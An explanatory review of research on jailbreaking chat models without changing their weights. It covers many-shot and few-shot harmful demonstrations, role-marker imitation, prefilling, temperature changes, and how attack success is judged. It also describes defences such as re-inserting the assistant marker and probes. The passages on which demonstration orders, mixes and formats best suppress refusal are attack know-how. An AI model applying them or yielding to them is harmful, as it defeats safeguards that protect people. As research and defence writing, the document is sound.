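# Why safety alignment of language models can be undone by in-context demonstrations and changes to decoding settings

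## How a chat model comes to refuse, and how refusal is measured

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or defrauding a relative. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), the input text, and the rule that software uses to pick each token from the network's predictions. Since 2023, researchers have found many cases in which a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse after someone changes the input text or the rule for picking tokens, without changing the weights.

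Small changes to the prompt or the decoding settings can stop a model from refusing. Some researchers precede the request with example dialogues in which an assistant answers questions it should have refused. Others alter the markers that separate one speaker from another, leave out an instruction to be safe, or change one number in the sampling settings. None of these changes takes much computing power. Their effect raises the question of whether the model refuses in general or only under the conditions in which developers trained and tested it.

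### Base models and safety training

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base model and a model with further training the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. The model with further training, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

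That further training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers in a question-and-answer format, still one token at a time. Preference training then uses whole answers. The model learns which of two answers people preferred, and so what to avoid as well as what to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score answers as people would, then adjust the first model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization trains the model on the pairs of answers directly, without a scoring model.

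Safety training uses these same methods, with refusals as the preferred answers to harmful requests. A model trained this way is called aligned. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by giving 330 harmful requests to two base models and their aligned versions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of the requests, and the aligned version for none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate was 85.4% for the base version and 2.1% for the aligned one.

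Researchers disagree about how much of the model this training changes. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert rejects this as a general account because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a wide range of reasoning tests. But his argument is about capabilities, and a model could get better at mathematics while its refusals stayed shallow, meaning confined mainly to the first few tokens of an answer.

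### One request through the chat format

A chat model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Software builds that sequence from a list of messages, each with a role. The system message, or system prompt, comes first and holds the developer's instructions. User messages hold what the person writes, and assistant messages hold the model's replies.

In Lambert's worked example, the system prompt is an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software places the instruction between a special token that opens the system's turn and another that closes it. It wraps the question the same way under the user's role, then ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it generates the closing token.

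These special tokens are role markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running such models, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence. If the last marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers are a matter of convention. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different ones despite sharing a base model, and each performs far worse with the wrong set.

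Developers often use the system prompt for safety as well as style. A safety prompt tells the model to answer safely. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B a safety prompt that first asks for helpful and honest answers, then rules out harmful, unethical or illegal content. Gemma-2-9B ran without the prompt because its chat format has no system role, so its refusals are not directly comparable with those of the other two models.

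Whoever assembles the list of messages can write the assistant's messages as well as the user's, so the model may not have produced any of them. This is the usual way to supply demonstrations, which are example requests with answers. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) inserts up to 128 of them as earlier turns before the real request. When demonstrations change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, this is called in-context learning. It is normally useful. For example, a few film reviews labelled good or bad are enough to get the model to label the next review in the same style. A related technique, prefilling, fixes the first tokens of the reply and lets the model continue from them. Hugging Face recommends it for getting answers in a set format such as JSON, a notation for structured data.

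### Picking the next token

For each position the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that turns those scores into text. It starts by converting the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's original probabilities. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. Many programs use it when the temperature is set to zero, because the formula would divide by zero.

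Two further settings exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when one token dominates. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) because searching for the most probable text gave repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution gave gibberish. They traced the gibberish to the tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens in the distribution's tail.

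The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka illustrates the settings with five candidate tokens, and the table adds a row for a temperature of 2.

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cut-off | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.183 | 0.066 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| T = 2 | 0.348 | 0.246 | 0.191 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
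| Top-k of 3, or top-p of 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 2 the least likely token is nearly three times as likely as before, which matters for refusal if that token begins a compliant answer. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the network uses the result to predict the next token, so an unusual early choice affects everything after it.

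Decoding settings have no standard values. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, uses a temperature of 0.8 by default. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults for several recent models, including a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64 for the Gemma 4 models. A refusal rate for "Llama 2" is therefore incomplete without the settings used, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the system prompt and decoding settings as part of the system under test.

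### What "undone" means, and for whom

A person who has a model's weights can undo its safety training by training it further. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the effect persists for everyone who uses that copy of the model.

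Demonstrations and decoding settings leave the aligned model's weights unchanged, so the refusals return when someone restores the original prompt or setting. "Undone" here means that the model's behaviour changes under particular conditions while its training remains intact.

How a person accesses the model determines which of these conditions they can change. Someone using a chat website usually writes only the user's messages, while the company's servers add the system prompt and role markers and set the decoding settings. That person can still paste an invented dialogue into a message, but the model receives it as user text, without the role markers that would divide it into real turns.

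A developer who uses the model through an API, an interface for other programs, has more control. They typically write the system prompt and can often supply earlier assistant turns and adjust some sampling settings. Providers differ in how much they allow. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let developers prefill the replies of its Claude models, and Lambert describes how OpenAI and others give their own instructions priority over the developer's. Providers can also screen the model's inputs and outputs.

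A user who downloads a model's weights faces none of these restrictions and can write any token sequence, drop the safety prompt, choose any decoding rule or fine-tune the model. Most of the experiments on decoding use downloaded models, so their results apply to a commercial service only to the extent that it offers the same controls. A prompt that defeats refusal adds little to what someone with the weights could already do with six steps of fine-tuning.

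### Requests, judges and rates

Researchers measure refusal by giving a model a fixed set of harmful requests and having a judge, usually a program, label the answers. Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 requests covering 11 kinds of harmful use, with GPT-4 as the judge. Dai and Patel pooled 1,404 requests from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the WildGuard test set. Some benchmarks also contain harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Howard and colleagues used 2,650 prompts, 1,350 of which a well-behaved model should answer.

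The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that an attack produced a harmful answer. The compliance rate is the share that the model does not refuse, which Dai and Patel compute as one minus the ratio of refusals to queries. The two rates can differ a great deal, because a model may answer without refusing and still produce nothing harmful.

The crudest judge searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a success. This works better than one might expect, since refusals are so uniform: in one test by Howard and colleagues, 87 of 91 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B began with the same four words. Other judges are classifiers, models trained on labelled answers, or general language models with written instructions. The instructions known as StrongREJECT ask whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and have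 the judge rate how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores zero, and so does a useless answer that doesn't refuse. An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625, which passes the common threshold of 0.5.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small models and scored each attack with all three kinds of judge. One attack translates the request into a language that is scarce in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under phrase matching, the highest of the eight, and 2.7% under a judge with the StrongREJECT instructions, the lowest. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

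Output can also lack a refusal because it is gibberish. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 2 with its default cut-off, their detector flagged 99.97% of the output as degenerate, and a phrase matcher would have scored most of that output as successful attacks. They changed the cut-off for that model. For every model, they counted refusals, coherent non-refusals and degenerate text separately.

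Developers may also want a model to answer some borderline questions rather than refuse them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method used in OpenAI's GPT-5 that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness within safety limits. Such a model may answer a borderline question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail, so its compliance rate is a poor measure of its safety.

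### Why two studies can disagree

In the results of Nguyen and colleagues, neither the classifier nor the StrongREJECT judge was consistently stricter. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT judge, while the translation attack scored far higher with the classifier. The judges may use different criteria for success or make different errors. Distinguishing these explanations would require independent labels for the same answers, which the study did not have.

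A judge's mistakes can make two equally harmful models appear different. Suppose, as Chouldechova and colleagues do, that two systems each give harmful answers half the time and that a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, it will report that 46% of the answers are harmful. If it catches 90% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it will report 60%. The second system looks more dangerous only because the judge misses fewer of its harmful answers and wrongly flags more of its harmless ones.

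A test may overstate how often a model fails if some of its requests are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which Llama 2 was counted as failing 31% of the time with no attack. One was a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of ten prompts on political activity, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

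The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Many studies count an attack as successful if any one of K answers passes the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests with no attack, at Ollama's default temperature. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT judge. The researchers also read the answers and informally estimated the rate at roughly 42%, which makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to gibberish.

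## Experiments that put harmful demonstrations in the prompt

Researchers can test how much refusal depends on context by keeping a harmful request the same and changing the text before it. In most of the experiments below, that text consists of harmful demonstrations, in which an assistant answers other requests it should have refused. Early tests used a handful of demonstrations, but later ones used hundreds, after developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

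### From one demonstration to twenty

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put up to 20 harmful demonstrations before each request. The demonstrations did not have to match the request's subject, so one set could be used for every request. The researchers tested four aligned models on AdvBench, a benchmark of about 500 harmful requests. They judged the answers with a phrase matcher and a classifier, and a person settled any disagreements between the two. The table gives the attack success rates.

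| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

The dashes mark prompts too long for the model's context window, which was 4,096 tokens for the three smaller models.

GPT-4's behavior hardly changed with five demonstrations, but with ten it answered almost half of the requests. The researchers took both the demonstrated requests and the test requests from AdvBench, so their results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, are better evidence of how well the effect generalizes. On HarmBench, GPT-4 answered 11% of requests with no demonstrations and 65% with 20.

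The method also needed little computation. Other attacks of the time ran the model hundreds of times to search for an effective prompt. Wei and colleagues counted a single forward pass (one run of the network over the prompt) for theirs, although this leaves out the work of preparing the demonstrations. On five open models, their readable prompts had an average success rate of 59.8% on HarmBench, against 58.8% for the best search method in their comparison, which used a computed string of tokens.

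### From five to 256

Context windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million in one case. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra room to test hundreds of demonstrations, mainly on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Each prompt was one long invented dialogue with the real request at the end, so the basic version of the attack needed API access.

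The harmful requests concerned violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods or content. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five demonstrations but worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompt length, nearly 70,000 tokens. A separate group within the team repeated the test on HarmBench with its own code and found that the attack succeeded more often than any other attack in that benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

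Counting harmful answers has a weakness at low rates. If demonstrations raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a sample of 100 answers will probably contain none in either case. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model made a particular harmful answer, without waiting for it to appear:

NLL = −E[log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)]

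Here q₁, a₁ and so on are the demonstrated requests and answers, q\* is the real request, and a\* is a harmful answer to it. E is the average over many such sets. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, falls as the harmful answer becomes more probable. It fell steadily as the researchers added demonstrations, following a power law. The demonstrations were therefore already making harmful answers more probable before those answers became common enough to count.

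The comparison across developers used an easier task, in which Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answered yes-or-no questions that test for malign traits such as psychopathy. About 128 demonstrations were enough for all five to adopt the malign answers. This number does not apply to harmful requests in general, because saying yes to such a question is very different from writing usable instructions for a crime.

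Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations for the attack to work. Anil and colleagues found similar curves when models learned harmless tasks from examples, and on many of these tasks larger models learned faster. If the attack relies on the same ability to learn from examples, a developer cannot easily prevent it without losing that ability.

### Changing the labels and the topic

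A long invented dialogue might lower refusals because it is formatted exactly like a chat, or because it supplies facts that the model reuses in its answer. Anil and colleagues tested the first possibility by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The task was to get the model to insult a user who had asked something harmless.

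Each change shifted the likelihood of an insult at a given number of demonstrations, but additional demonstrations still raised that likelihood at about the same rate. The unfamiliar labels seemed to make the attack more effective. The researchers suggest that safety training had not covered those formats, but they did not test this.

To test the effect of topic, they kept the real requests on deception but took the demonstrations from other categories. Demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations on deception. They found the same pattern for most of the other categories they tested.

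The narrow set failed even though its prompts also contained many harmful demonstrations, so a large number of demonstrations was not sufficient. One explanation is that a narrow set suggests an assistant that answers questions about discrimination, while a varied set suggests one that answers anything. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it directly.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

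In a harmful demonstration, the assistant complies with a harmful request. Dai and Patel separated the effect of the compliance from that of the harmful content by adding benign demonstrations, in which the assistant helpfully answers a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. (These differ from safe demonstrations, in which the assistant refuses a harmful request.) If a model learns only that the assistant does what it is told, benign demonstrations should weaken refusal as much as harmful ones.

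The paper proposes three hypotheses about what determines whether the model complies with the final request. In these hypotheses, N_b is the number of benign demonstrations, N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations, and f is an unknown function.

- Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance is f(N_b + N_h), so the two kinds are interchangeable.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, it is f(N_h). The model already answers harmless requests, so examples of its doing so carry no news.
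- Under the joint-count hypothesis, it is f(N_b, N_h). Both kinds matter, but not equally. Benign demonstrations may raise compliance with harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, all of which have downloadable weights. They ran each of the 1,404 harmful requests with two random draws of demonstrations, giving 2,808 answers per condition. They took the benign demonstrations from everyday chat and cut every demonstration to at most 2,000 characters to limit differences in length.

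To test the total-count hypothesis, the researchers fixed the total at between 4 and 128 demonstrations and raised the harmful share from zero to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. The hypothesis predicts that compliance will not change with the harmful share. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis at every total. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance stayed low throughout. The test also rejected the hypothesis for that model at the larger totals, but this result depended on which benign demonstrations the researchers used.

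They then held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added benign ones, and fitted this equation to the results:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of compliance, and P / (1 − P) is the odds. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of adding benign demonstrations. It should be near zero under the harmful-count hypothesis, positive under amplification and negative under dilution. The last column of the table converts β₂ into the factor by which the odds of compliance change when the number of benign demonstrations rises from 0 to 31.

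| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Result | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | Dilution | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | Dilution | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | No significant effect | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | Slight amplification | × 1.12 |

The results are therefore consistent with the harmful-count hypothesis for OLMo but not for Llama and Gemma, in which 31 harmless exchanges roughly halve the odds of compliance. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but small, and that model hardly responds to demonstrations of either kind. Dai and Patel suspect that its developer, OpenAI, trained it to resist long runs of harmful demonstrations but not mixtures of harmful and harmless ones, though they have no direct evidence of this.

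In one condition, Llama received 64 demonstrations, 16 of them harmful, and complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. Benign examples can therefore more than offset the harmful ones. Dai and Patel propose that ordinary helpful conversation reinforces the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, even though most of it is unrelated to safety.

Benign and harmful demonstrations might also differ in other ways, such as subject or style, so the researchers repeated the test with two other sources of benign requests. The first was a benchmark of harmless questions that touch on sensitive subjects. For the second, a language model rewrote the harmful requests into harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that a request for instructions to build a bomb became one about building a PC. The researchers trimmed these examples to match the harmful ones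 in length. Compliance in the three susceptible models again rose with the share of harmful demonstrations, so neither subject nor sentence structure explains the difference.

These compliance rates do not measure how harmful the answers were. Llama complied 33.8% of the time with no demonstrations, which suggests that the pool includes many requests the model never refused reliably. Changes in a model's rate are more informative here than any single rate.

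### Order, and copying without complying

In those tests the harmful demonstrations came last, directly before the real request. Dai and Patel also placed them first, in the middle, at random, or in alternation with the benign ones. With 32 of each kind, Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most often when the harmful demonstrations came last and least often when they came first or in the middle. The gap in compliance between last and first was 35 percentage points for Gemma, about 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Order made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-20B.

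This recency effect can outweigh the number of demonstrations. When 16 of 64 demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if those 16 came last and with between 22% and 32% in the other orders. It complied with 22.4% when given no demonstrations, so the least effective order had almost no effect. When 48 of the 64 were harmful, alternating them with the others led to slightly more compliance than putting them last (72.5% against 68.3%). The effect seems to require only that some harmful demonstrations come near the end.

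The recency effect also helps to interpret the dilution result. The benign demonstrations in that test came before the harmful ones, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the request. The benign demonstrations still lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma, even though their earlier position gave them less influence.

In a further experiment, Dai and Patel tested whether a model that copies the style of the demonstrations also copies their compliance. They began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either the label "Answer:" or an agreeable phrase, and checked separately whether the model's reply contained those words and whether it complied. Half of the 64 demonstrations were harmful.

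Llama copied the label from the demonstrations in 86.9% of its refusals, so the demonstrations influenced its format even when it refused. Gemma used the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. GPT-OSS-20B mostly gave a standard refusal and copied neither opening.

The agreeable phrase also raised compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma, so a result from one model family does not reliably predict the result in another. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious or may disrupt the way it normally begins a compliant answer.

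### Content or length

A prompt with 128 demonstrations is also much longer than the request alone. Models often perform worse on long inputs, so length itself might weaken refusal, whatever the text contains.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, argue that prompt length is the main factor. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, each preceded by up to 128,000 tokens of text. When they filled that space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful demonstrations, the success rate followed the length of the prompt more closely than the number of demonstrations. They also replaced the harmful demonstrations with benign ones, continuous prose, or meaningless dummy text. In the Llama models, success rates were often at least as high with these replacements as with harmful demonstrations.

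The main experiments behind those results opened the prompt with an instruction that itself pushed the model toward unsafe behaviour. When a safe instruction replaced it, the models mostly resisted, though attacks succeeded more often near the maximum length. The study therefore measures how prompt length changes the effect of a malicious instruction, not whether length alone undoes safety training. Even with the malicious instruction, the success rate rose at first as prompts got longer, then fell, and rose again toward the limit.

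Kim and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from varied topics, unlike Anil and colleagues. Kim's team points out that it took its demonstrations from public datasets, while Anil's team generated new ones with a model that had no safety training. The difference in results might be explained if the public examples were already in the models' training data, but neither team tested this.

Length had a weaker effect in other controls. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened the harmful material in a prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. For Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate of harmful answers fell slightly, because the models sometimes replied that the repetition confused them. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rate rose considerably, but only when the text approached the maximum input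 length. This matches the late rise that Kim and colleagues saw.

For comparison, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models on 100 AdvBench requests in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. In the control condition, a plainly worded harmful request sits inside a long text that is followed by a neutral question. On average, the share of safe outcomes was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only to 96%.

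An attack counts as successful only if the judge gives the answer the top score of five, so some partly harmful answers may be counted as safe. Even so, 64,000 tokens is close to the length of the longest prompts in the Claude 2.0 experiments, and that much extra text had little effect on explicit refusals in most of the 15 models.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that long harmless text in the prompt lowered refusal in some models, and that text on the same subject as the request had a much larger effect than unrelated text.

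The strongest evidence that the content of demonstrations matters, and not just prompt length, comes from experiments that hold length roughly constant. In Dai and Patel's tests, prompts with the same number of demonstrations, cut to similar lengths, produced more compliance as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. In the Claude 2.0 experiments, a varied set of harmful demonstrations succeeded where a narrow set failed. Length alone cannot explain either result. But length does weaken refusal in some models, especially the Llama models near their input limit and Gemini 3 Flash, so a study that adds demonstrations without controlling for length may overstate the demonstrations' effect.

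### Commercial models of 2026

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 date from 2023, and developers have since had time to train models to resist harmful demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that accept both text and images, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the attack success rates for text.

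| Harmful demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% |

A dozen demonstrations thus still had a large effect on two recent commercial models. But the researchers had altered both the demonstrations and the real requests to make them more effective, with the help of a separate open model. The rates with no demonstrations also come from altered requests. Halving the strength of the alteration lowered GPT-5.4's rate with eight demonstrations only from 35.7% to 34.6%, which suggests that the demonstrations caused much of the effect. The published comparison doesn't include a test with no alteration, which would settle the matter.

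The choice of requests may also inflate the rates. The benchmark covers 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policies once restricted, including legal, financial and medical advice as well as malware and fraud. An ordinary answer to a health question could therefore count as a successful attack.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the mix of harmful and benign demonstrations. With eight demonstrations in total, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 12.2% when two were harmful to 28.6% when four were and 35.7% when all eight were. The table shows a rate of 29.2% for GPT-5.4 with four harmful demonstrations alone, so adding four benign ones made almost no difference. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, adding them clearly diluted the effect, lowering the rate from 37.6% to 30.1%. This difference between the models resembles the one between OLMo and Gemma, although Zhang and colleagues use "benign" more broadly, for any example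 that favours safe behaviour, including a refusal.

Varied demonstrations also worked better on GPT-5.4. Eight harmful demonstrations from a single category gave a success rate of 26.2%, while one from each of eight categories gave 41.9%. This supports the finding on Claude 2.0 over the contrary one on the Llama and Qwen models, although, unlike on Claude 2.0, a narrow set still worked to some extent.

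The robust exception, GPT-OSS-20B, is an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and it resisted 128 unaltered demonstrations. Its resistance is hard to compare with GPT-5.4's apparent weakness because the two studies used different requests, judges and demonstrations. The GPT-OSS-20B result still shows that a model can keep refusing after many harmful examples.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Changing one feature of the prompt at a time shows which features alter a model's answers, but several processes inside the network could still produce the same answers. For example, only 0.1% of Gemma's refusals copied the format of the demonstrations. Dai and Patel interpret this as an override, in which a model that is going to refuse discards whatever else it has picked up from the prompt. But if Gemma's refusals nearly always open with the same few words, as those of Qwen2.5-7B did in the test by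 Howard and colleagues, there is no place for the agreeable phrase to appear, which would explain the 0.1% without an override.

In Llama, benign demonstrations lowered compliance well below the rate with no demonstrations. If they only drew the model's attention away from the harmful demonstrations, compliance would fall no further than that rate, so something in the harmless conversation must push toward refusal. A reinforced "helpful and harmless" character would do this, but so might the prompt's resemblance to the ordinary conversations in safety training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure token probabilities or activity inside the network.

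## Experiments on role markers and safety prompts

Besides requests and answers, a prompt contains role markers and often a safety prompt. Researchers can change either one without changing the harmful request. Some of these changes stop the model from refusing, while others restore refusal after harmful demonstrations or a prefilled answer have suppressed it.

### How a model knows who is speaking

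Safety training usually uses one chat format, in which role markers are the model's only indication of who wrote what. A model may therefore fail to apply its training to a conversation in an unfamiliar format. Anil and colleagues gave this explanation for why changing the speaker labels made their attack more effective. An attacker can also imitate the familiar format within a prompt. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2024) found that adding a model's own role markers to harmful demonstrations raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from near zero to a high level. A company that assembles the prompt on its own servers can guard against such imitation by treating any role markers in a user's message as ordinary text.

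### The tokens between request and answer

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, which they call the template region. These tokens are the same for every request, but the network's activations there (the numbers it computes at each token) vary with the request, because attention lets each position gather information from earlier ones. The template region comes after the request, so it can collect information about whether the request is harmful.

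The researchers gave six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length. An attention head is one of the many units that carry information between positions. For each head, they added up the attention that the last token before the answer gave to a region R, then compared the averages for the two kinds of request:

δ_R = α_R(harmful) − α_R(harmless)

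Here α_R is the average attention to the region. A positive δ_R means the head attends more to that region when the request is harmful. Many heads shifted their attention from the request to the template region.

A shift in attention might have no effect on the answer, so Leong and colleagues also intervened directly. They ran a model on a harmful request, replaced its activations in one region with those from a harmless request, and measured the change in the probability of compliance:

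IE = P(comply | harmful request, activations replaced) − P(comply | harmful request)

The indirect effect (IE) was larger when Leong and colleagues replaced activations in the template region than when they replaced those at the request itself. They conclude that models rely too heavily on a summary that forms in the template region, so an attack only has to distort that summary.

Part of this result follows from how such networks operate. The network computes the first token of its answer from its activations at the last template token, so any information about the request that affects the first token must reach that position. A large effect there would appear even in a model that did not rely too heavily on the template. The attention shift is harder to explain this way, because harmless requests pass through the same template tokens without causing it.

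### Putting the marker back in mid-answer

If the assistant's marker helps cause a refusal at the start of an answer, it might also do so partway through. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this with prefilling in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Aligned models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply and used its answers. They put the first part of such an answer in the assistant's turn, let the model under test continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

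A prefill of 25 tokens reduced the refusal rate on AdvBench from almost 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but with a 100-token prefill it refused less than 25% of the time.

While the model is writing, the defence software copies the conversation so far at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and adds the tokens that open an assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens on the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues.

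A second version generates no extra text. It inserts the marker and passes the network's activations there to a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The researchers trained the probe on 600,000 examples from 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations. It classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly and consistently outperformed a probe that read the last ordinary token of the answer.

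The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. The last column gives the share of XSTest questions wrongly flagged. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Dashes mark rows with no separate check.

| Defence | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HEx-PHI | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | – |
| Extra training to refuse in mid-answer | 58.1% | 47.0% | – |
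| Assistant marker inserted again | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Question asking whether the answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Probe at the inserted marker | 100% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

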